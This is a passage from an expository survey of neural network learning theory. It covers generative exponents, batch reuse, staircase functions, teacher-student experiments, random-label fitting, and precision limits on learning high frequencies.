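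This procedure replaces y with a transformed label T(y) that is 1 above 2, −1 below −2 and 0 in between, which lowers the target's information exponent from 3 to 1. Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent k* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For every polynomial, k* is at most 2, and it equals 2 exactly when the polynomial is even, because u and −u then give the same labels and no transformation changes that. For z²e^(−z²), the information and generative exponents are both 4, and Damian and colleagues constructed smooth link functions with any generative exponent.

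They also proved that a statistical-query algorithm with polynomially many queries needs about d^(k*/2) examples when k* ≥ 2, and gave an efficient algorithm that matches this rate. For z²e^(−z²) and d = 1,000, that is about a million examples, although brute-force search would need only a few thousand. For correlational queries, such as the gradient of the squared loss at fixed weights, the bound is d^(k/2), where k is the information exponent.

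### Reusing examples

Gradient descent can transform the labels without any change to the loss if it uses the same example twice. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, explain this with a single neuron that starts at w = 0. Keeping only the part of the gradient that involves the label, the first step gives w = η·y·σ′(0)·x. On the same example, the neuron's input is now

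w·x = η·σ′(0)·|x|²·y,

so the second step adds η·y·σ′(w·x)·x. Since |x|² is about d, a step size near 1/d makes w·x a moderate multiple of y. The second step therefore multiplies x by y·σ′(cy) for some constant c, which is a nonlinear function of the label. On a fresh example x′ this would not happen, because x·x′ is only about √d, and the neuron's input would be close to zero.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two gradient steps on the same batch, with a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, are enough to find many directions that one-pass training misses. They ran simulations with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples. When the target was the third Hermite polynomial, a ReLU neuron clearly overlapped with the target direction after two steps, while one-pass training learned nothing.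 When the target was the fourth Hermite polynomial, which is even, both methods failed within the few steps tested.

Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained on reused batches learns any polynomial single-index target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For other link functions, their bound is d^(k*−1) when k* ≥ 2. The theorem covers networks with specially chosen polynomial activations, whose hidden layer is trained before the output layer. In an experiment on h₃, a standard network of 1,024 ReLU neurons trained repeatedly on one batch reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while one-pass SGD still had almost no overlap with u at sample sizes of order d².

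*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best rate so far for general link functions. For every generative exponent k*, its gradient-based method for two-layer networks needs d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for statistical queries. The method adds random perturbations to the weights, which makes it less like ordinary SGD than batch reuse is. If u has only s nonzero coordinates, with s well below √d, about s^(k*) examples are enough. With s = 10 and k* = 4, that is about 10,000, whatever d is.

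Transforming labels can't help when the target is even and has exponent 2, but reusing examples sometimes does. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies z² and a bounded, truncated version of it. Under the loss −y·f(x), gradient flow on the full data set needs about d log d examples for z², no better than one-pass SGD, because a few examples with very large labels dominate the gradient. For the truncated version, it needs only about d. With the squared loss and small starting weights, about log d steps then recover u exactly.

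### Kernel methods on the same targets

Kernel methods, including networks in the lazy regime, cannot adapt their features to u. Lee and colleagues recall that such methods need about d^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q, even if it depends on only one direction. The table gives the resulting numbers of examples for d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Link function | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Kernel | One-pass SGD | Best gradient method |
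|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 1 | 10⁹ | 10³ | 10³ |
| z² | 2 | 2 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 10³ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10³ |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10³ |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | not a polynomial | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |

The highest degree in the link function's Hermite expansion determines how many samples the kernel method needs, and the lowest nonzero degree determines how many one-pass SGD needs. The two sample counts differ greatly when a target has a low-degree part that reveals u and a high-degree part that is hard to fit with fixed features, as z³ does. For z³ − 3z, the lowest and highest degrees are the same, and one-pass SGD needs fewer samples than the kernel method by only one factor of d.

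### Staircases

With several hidden directions, finding one can make it easier to find the next. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden bits among d, with each bit coded as 1 or −1:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The second target is a parity of four bits. At a random start, the gradient for a neuron's weight on one of these bits is proportional to the product of its weights on the other three, which is about d^(−3/2). The neuron therefore has to align with all four bits at once, which takes SGD about d³ steps.

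The first function, called a staircase, has the same top term but takes only about d steps to learn. The term z₁ gives a strong signal immediately, so the neurons soon have a sizeable weight on z₁. The term z₁z₂ then contributes a slope for the weight on z₂ proportional to the weight on z₁, which is no longer small. The same then happens for z₃ and z₄ in turn.

The leap L of a function measures the hardest step in this process. It is the largest number of new coordinates that any term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the terms introduce 1, 2 and 4 new coordinates, so L = 4. With Gaussian inputs, a new coordinate that appears through a Hermite polynomial of degree j counts j times, so for a single hidden direction the leap is the information exponent.

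Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass SGD on ordinary fully connected networks needs about d^(L−1) steps, and at least d, for nearly all such targets with leap L. They proved a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks with smooth activations whose layers were trained separately with projected gradient steps. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already shown that leap 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning functions of binary inputs from order d examples in the mean-field regime.

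The loss should then fall in stages, with a plateau before the network learns each new group of coordinates. Abbe and colleagues saw this when they trained both layers of a 300-neuron network together on a target with 100 input bits and terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14. The network learned the first term in roughly d steps, the next two in about d³ each and the last in about d⁴.

Adding a term to the target can therefore make training much faster. With 100 bits, and ignoring constants and logarithms, learning z₁z₂z₃z₄ takes about a million steps, while learning z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, which has leap 2, takes about a hundred. The extra term doesn't help a kernel method, which needs about d⁴ = 10⁸ examples for any function of degree 4 on bits.

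Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that reusing examples could not reduce the number needed below d^(L/2). The two-step result of Dandi and colleagues disproved this by showing that order d examples are enough for many targets, whatever the leap. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent in the same way to targets that depend on several directions, and the resulting exponent is never larger than the leap.

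*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-layer networks trained one layer at a time can learn multi-index polynomials at the best rate for such networks, about d examples and d² computing time. The derivative of the loss function serves as the label transformation. Near the start, each neuron behaves like power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the vector lines up with the matrix's dominant direction. If the hidden layer trains for too short a time, noise remains in the weights. If it trains for too long, all the neurons align with the strongest hidden direction and miss the others. In the proof, hidden-layer training therefore stops at an intermediate time.

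Their theorem requires a smooth activation that is flat at zero, which excludes the ReLU. It also requires that the transformed labels reveal all the hidden directions at once, and they don't know how to extend it to targets whose directions must be found one after another. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) adds that even at generative exponent 2, efficient algorithms can need far more data than brute force, either because the labels are noisy or because the learner has to tell several hidden directions apart.

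### When approximation does predict training

The number of neurons a target needs is a poor guide to how much training it needs, since z³ and z³ − 3z need about the same number of neurons but different amounts of training. Shallow networks' failure to approximate a target is more informative, because it can rule out learning by deep networks too. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a target only if shallow networks can approximate it at least weakly, meaning somewhat better than a trivial guess.

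The connection is plausible because the informative part of a gradient is an average of the label times some function of the input. If that average is large enough to guide training, the function is correlated with the target and so weakly approximates it. The theorem implies that shallow networks can then weakly approximate the target too.

The result applies to some standard examples of the advantage of deep networks over shallow ones, such as sawtooths with exponentially many teeth, which a shallow network of moderate size cannot approximate. Malach and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can't learn such functions efficiently on a deep network either. This is consistent with Ganguli and Constantinescu's training runs on sawtooths, which stalled.

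The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as large parities show.

A two-layer network may be able to approximate a target weakly but not closely, and extra depth can help training in such cases. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2022) proved this for ball indicators, which are 1 if |x| ≤ λ and 0 otherwise, with λ between 1 and 2. The deeper network has one hidden layer of random, fixed neurons and applies one more nonlinearity to their weighted sum, clipping it to the range from 0 to 1. The clipping produces the sharp edge, so the sum only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside. Gradient descent on the output weights then learns the ball to any accuracy ε, with width, sample size and number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

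The clipping makes the loss non-convex even though the hidden layer is fixed, and such a loss can have exponentially many poor local minima. The proof shows that the gradient still points towards good output weights from a standard random start. The constants in Safran and Lee's theorem are enormous, and the network must have at least 12,000⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, neurons.

Two-layer networks do worse without the clipping, which Safran and Lee derive from Eldan and Shamir's theorem. That theorem's target is a combination of about d² thin shells, each the difference of two balls. If two-layer networks of moderate width could approximate every ball very closely, a sum of such networks would approximate the whole target, which the theorem rules out. So, for a suitable input distribution, there is a ball that every two-layer network approximates with squared error of at least order 1/d⁴, unless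 its width is exponential in d. At d = 100 this error is around 10⁻⁸, so the result doesn't exclude approximations good enough for most purposes.

A second theorem gives a stronger conclusion, but only for gradient descent with smooth activations and limited step sizes. The inputs are sums of two random unit vectors, and for some ball, reaching an error ε below 1/400 takes time exponential in the smaller of d and 1/√ε. For a fixed ε, the bound is therefore only polynomial in d. The clipped network has a clear advantage when the required error shrinks as d grows, because its training time stays polynomial in d and 1/ε.

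## Experiments on functions the network can represent

The theorems about how much computation training takes assume idealised conditions, such as special activations or layers trained one at a time, but experiments can use more ordinary training. If the target is a function that the network can represent or closely approximate, a poor result must come from the training, the data or the computer's arithmetic.

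### Easy and hard teachers

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, measured how often a student finds a teacher of exactly its own width. They compared three kinds of teacher:

- Spread-out teachers have hidden weight vectors that point in directions as different as possible. Half of their output weights are +1 and half are −1.
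- Random teachers have normally distributed weights and no biases.
- Clustered teachers have weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, and all their output weights are +1.

Each student network was trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs. A solver followed gradient flow for up to two hours, then a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, refined the weights for up to two more. A run counted as a success if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸, and a wide gap in loss separated these runs from the rest. Each entry in the table is the share of 1,500 runs that succeeded, for ReLU networks with two-dimensional inputs.

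| Neurons in teacher and student | Spread-out teachers | Random teachers | Clustered teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |

Sandbrink and colleagues ran the four-neuron setting twice, independently, and got nearly the same counts. With random teachers, for example, 727 runs succeeded the first time and 725 the second. At 16 neurons, only about a fifth of the runs finished, and at most a tenth of those succeeded. More inputs made the task easier up to a point. For random teachers with four neurons, the success rate rose from 48% at two inputs to 79% at eight, but was 63% at 16 inputs, where a third of the runs did not finish.

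These teachers are much harder than Safran and Shamir's perpendicular ones, which gradient descent always seemed to find at widths below six. The weight vectors of four neurons with two inputs cannot all be perpendicular to one another. The students also had to learn the biases, which Safran and Shamir left out, and the signs of the output weights, which they fixed.

### Two ways to fail

In many failed runs, at least one student neuron had its bend outside the data, so it was either off for every example or on for every example. In the other failed runs, all the bends lay among the data, but the student still got stuck. Clustered teachers produced more failures of the first kind, and spread-out teachers produced more of the second.

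To separate the effects of direction and sign, Sandbrink and colleagues also tried spread-out teachers with equal signs and clustered teachers with mixed signs. Both did only slightly better than the original clustered teachers. Equal signs mostly drove neurons out of the data, and mixed signs mostly led to minima inside it.

An analysis of two neurons without biases assumes infinitely many Gaussian inputs and output weights that adjust instantly. Under these assumptions, the loss has no spurious minima if the teacher's output weights have equal signs. If the signs are opposite, both student neurons can settle on the same teacher neuron. In ordinary training on 10,000 points, however, students did slightly worse with equal signs than with opposite ones, so the absence of spurious minima in the idealised problem didn't guarantee success in the real one. One difference is that infinite Gaussian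 data have no edge for a neuron to move beyond.

The sign of the output weight also matters for a single neuron. When the student's output weight started with the wrong sign, no run matched the teacher, whatever the starting angle. The hidden weight vector and the output weight both started at size 0.1, and gradient flow cannot change the output weight's sign when the two sizes start equal. Starting signs also determined the outcome for the two-neuron networks of Tinaz and colleagues.

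To fix this, Sandbrink and colleagues trained the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly, so that the output weights could change sign before any neuron moved outside the range of the data. This raised the success rate, and the opposite change lowered it. Replacing gradient flow with Adam did not help.

### Failures that tuning removes

A poor run may be due to a bad step size or stopping too early, not a failure of the architecture. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) gives an example with two-layer ReLU networks trained on pairs of elements from a group of order 47. A first attempt, with a step size of 0.003 and 20,000 steps, reached an accuracy of only 0.65. A scan of three step sizes and four strengths of weight decay, with up to 150,000 steps, then gave an accuracy above 0.99 in nine of the twelve settings.

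This objection applies less to the runs of Sandbrink and colleagues, because their second-order method continued long after ordinary training would have stopped. However, their counts include every saved run, whether or not it had fully converged.

### Students wider than the teacher

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, ran an early version of the test with more inputs. They labelled random examples with a random two-layer network of 150 inputs and 60 ReLU neurons, then used SGD to train students with 60, 120, 240 and 480 neurons. The wider students converged much faster. Livni and colleagues plot the speed of training but do not count how often each width recovers the teacher. Huang and colleagues do count this in their 10,000 simulated runs, and also found that a few extra neurons helped greatly.

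Livni and colleagues also compared SGD with an algorithm that has a guarantee. They used the activation t² and added neurons one at a time. For ReLU, finding the best next neuron is NP-hard. For t², the best next neuron maximises or minimises a sum of the form

c₁(w·x₁)² + … + cₙ(w·xₙ)²

over vectors w of length 1, and the solution is an eigenvector of a d × d matrix, which a computer finds quickly. The test data were 200,000 image patches, some showing pedestrians, with half kept for testing. With 40 neurons, the greedy algorithm had a slightly lower test error than SGD on the same architecture, and it ran much faster. Nobody knows the best possible error on these images, but the greedy result gives a level that a 40-neuron network can reach.

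### Fitting random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers pointed out that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any n distinct points with d inputs. Like the recipe of Hornik and colleagues, the construction sorts the points by their projection on one direction p, but it uses a single ReLU per point:

f(x) = a₁ReLU(p·x − b₁) + … + aₙReLU(p·x − bₙ),

with b₁ below the smallest projection and each later bₖ between projections k − 1 and k. Neuron k is off at all the points before the k-th, so we can choose the output weights one after another. All the neurons share p, so the network has d + n + n different weights. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072.

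The same group found that SGD drives the training error of standard image networks almost to zero even when the labels are random. The networks memorise the labels but do no better than chance on new images, because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

When many networks fit the data, the starting weights influence which one training finds. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) compares two starting scales on 32 perpendicular inputs with random labels. One start gave each hidden neuron a weight vector of length 10⁻³⁰/√m, where m is the width, and the other was the standard He initialisation. As the width grew, the total squared size of the trained weights approached the theoretical minimum after the tiny start but kept increasing after the standard one. Each result is the average of three runs, which differed little. The step size was 1 for the tiny start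 and 0.001 for the standard one, so the starting scale may not be the only cause.

### Smooth functions and the theory-to-practice gap

Approximation theory shows that very accurate networks exist for smooth functions. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested whether training finds them. They trained fully connected ReLU networks, mostly with several hidden layers, on functions of one to eight variables, using up to about 1,000 random samples. They repeated each test on 20 random data sets and measured the error on a much larger grid, which had about 1.9 million points for functions of eight variables.

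The trained networks rarely reached more than four correct digits, even on extremely smooth functions. A polynomial method reliably reached six or seven. It uses compressed sensing to look for a combination of about 3,000 candidate polynomials in which most coefficients are close to zero.

The optimiser made a large difference to the training loss. On one function of a single variable, with 750 samples and networks with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, plain SGD did not reach the target loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in any of 20 trials of 50,000 passes through the data. Reducing the step size during training didn't help. Adam with a shrinking step size reached the target in fewer than 14,000 passes in all 20 trials.

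A low training loss still did not produce an accurate function. In double precision, Adcock and Dexter trained to a loss of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at the training points. An error of 10⁻⁴ over the whole region is thousands of times larger. Training had all but solved its own problem, and the network was wrong between the samples. In the terms of the three-part decomposition, most of that shortfall is estimation error. (The single-precision runs say less about this, since a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷ already allows a typical error of 0.0007.)

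The comparison has two limitations. All the networks started from the same random seed, so the 20 trials measure variation from the data but not from the starting weights. The polynomial method also had a small advantage, because Adcock and Dexter set its error tolerance using the target's true coefficients, which a user would not know.

They also proved that a suitable architecture and training procedure can match the polynomial method on very smooth functions. Because this network imitates polynomials, it has the same weaknesses. On functions with jumps, where the polynomial method fails, ordinary trained networks achieved some accuracy.

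### Rounding errors and high frequencies

A computer's limited precision adds a source of error that the three-part decomposition leaves out. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Why shallow networks struggle to approximate and learn high frequencies*, isolated it with a test that involves no gradient descent. They fixed evenly spaced bends on the interval from −1 to 1 and computed the best output weights directly. For comparison, they repeated the fit with hat functions, each a small tent over two neighbouring segments. Both methods can produce the same broken lines, so the results would agree in exact arithmetic. The target was arctan(25x), which rises steeply near zero. The table shows the largest error.

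| Functions combined | Arithmetic | ReLU neurons | Hat functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | single precision | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | single precision | 0.072 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | double precision | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | double precision | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In single precision, ten times as many neurons gave no improvement. Neighbouring ReLUs are almost identical functions, so the fit has to build fine detail from small differences between large numbers. With bends 0.002 apart, a hat of height 1 is

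500·ReLU(x + 0.002) − 1,000·ReLU(x) + 500·ReLU(x − 0.002).

The matrix of overlaps between the neurons measures how serious this is. Its eigenvectors are close to waves. The k-th has about k/2 cycles on the interval, and its eigenvalue shrinks like 1/k⁴. Standard software discards directions whose eigenvalue is less than nε times the largest one, where n is the number of neurons and ε is the precision of the arithmetic (2⁻²³ in single and 2⁻⁵² in double). Ignoring constants, the software therefore keeps about 17 waves in single precision with 100 neurons, and about 10 with 1,000.

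A network also needs at least k neurons to represent k waves, so k⁵ can be at most about 1/ε. This limits a network of any width to about 24 waves in single precision and 1,351 in double. With ten inputs, the limits fall to about two and five waves per direction. These counts apply when the hidden weights stay near evenly spread starting values. Universal approximation still holds, but the weights that achieve it may need more digits than the computer stores.

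Gradient descent is slow to learn the same waves. If the bends are fixed, the eigenvalues set the speed, as in the lazy regime. Training time then grows roughly as k⁴, so a wave with ten times as many cycles takes about 10,000 times as long. This tendency to learn slowly varying functions first is called frequency bias. When the bends move too, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small steps needs a number of steps at least proportional to k to halve the error in the k-th wave. In a sufficiently wide network whose output weights vary little from one neuron to the next, the number is at least proportional to k². The proofs assume a single input, evenly spaced starting bends and bounded output weights. They give only lower bounds, so moving the bends may save less time than the change from k⁴ to k² suggests.

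Large starting weights can give a network with a smooth activation high frequencies from the beginning, so training mostly has to combine them. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of width 512 with Adam on a narrow spike, using several smooth activations and drawing the starting hidden weights from the range −s to s. The sine and tanh networks did well at s = 256 and s = 512, but worse at s = 768, where 512 neurons were too few to cover such rapidly varying functions. Large starting weights do not help ReLU networks in this way, because rescaling a hidden neuron is equivalent to rescaling its output weight.

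Frequency bias can also be useful when the data are noisy. In another test, the labels were cos(3πx) − sin(πx) plus random noise of up to 0.5 in either direction. With 1,000 samples, a fit using 1,000 hat functions fit the noise and had a mean squared error of 0.059. A ReLU network of the same size, trained with Adam in double precision, fit little of the noise and had an error of 0.0035.

### When the samples are too few for any method

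Better training cannot fully close the gap between approximation theory and practice, because the samples may not contain enough information to recover the function. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, consider all functions on the unit cube that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights can approximate to within n^(−α) at every point, for every n and a fixed α. They ask how accurately any method with unlimited computing time can recover such a function from its values at m points.

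Take networks with two hidden layers and weights no larger than 1. We can see where the answer comes from by hiding a small bump:

- Divide the cube into Nᵈ cells and place a bump of height h over one of them. Its sides have slope of about hN.
- With weights of at most 1, a network needs about hN of them to produce that slope. Smaller networks can do little better than output zero, which is wrong by h at the top of the bump.
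- The function therefore belongs to the class if h is at most about (hN)^(−α), which allows h = N^(−α/(1+α)).
- If m is less than Nᵈ, some cell contains no sample. A bump there, an upside-down bump there and the zero function all give the same m values. Any method returns the same answer for all three, so it is wrong by at least h for one of them.

Setting m to about Nᵈ gives an error of about

m^(−α/(d(1+α))).

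Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that this exponent is the best possible, and that the bound also holds on average for methods that choose samples at random, including SGD. With d = 10 and α = 2, the exponent is 1/15. Halving the error takes 1.4 times as many network weights but about 33,000 times as many samples.

The gap is smaller for the average error. For α = 2 the root-mean-square error cannot fall faster than m^(−7/6), and some method achieves about m^(−1/3), whatever the number of inputs. That method may be too slow to use in practice.

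This theorem does not fully explain the experiments, because it applies when the learner knows only that networks approximate the target well. Adcock and Dexter used very smooth targets, and the same number of samples was enough for the polynomial method, which exploits smoothness, to recover them accurately. Training fitted the networks closely to the data but picked a less accurate function among those that fit. A better optimiser for the same loss would not necessarily pick a more accurate one.

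Grohs and Voigtlaender also require at least two hidden layers. A two-layer ReLU network with two or more inputs cannot make a bump that is zero outside a small region, so the argument above does not directly apply to it.

### From small tests to large systems

We can't use the failure rates from these experiments to estimate how often large-scale training fails. The largest teachers of Sandbrink and colleagues have 16 neurons, and a run counts as a success only if the student matches the teacher almost exactly. For a large system trained on text or images, no one knows a teacher or its width, so we don't know whether the system has fewer neurons than its target needs or a thousand times more. The failure rates above depend strongly on that ratio. More neurons also made the small problems harder, while more inputs, up to eight, made them easier. Real images and sentences are not Gaussian,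 and large systems have many layers.

The success of large systems is equally weak evidence that training finds global minima. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, a typical network of width 20 stuck at a spurious minimum still explained about 99% of the variance, so an observer who didn't know the teacher would have called it a success. People also choose a system's step size, width and initialization scale after seeing which ones work, and systems trained with settings that failed rarely become products.

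If the training loss reaches zero, training has found a global minimum of that loss, but the random-label experiments show that this can happen without any learning. Many large systems never reach zero loss. A model that predicts the next word cannot do so on a large body of text in which the same words have different continuations. Its lowest possible loss is a positive number that nobody can compute, so a loss curve that has levelled off may be close to that number or well above it.
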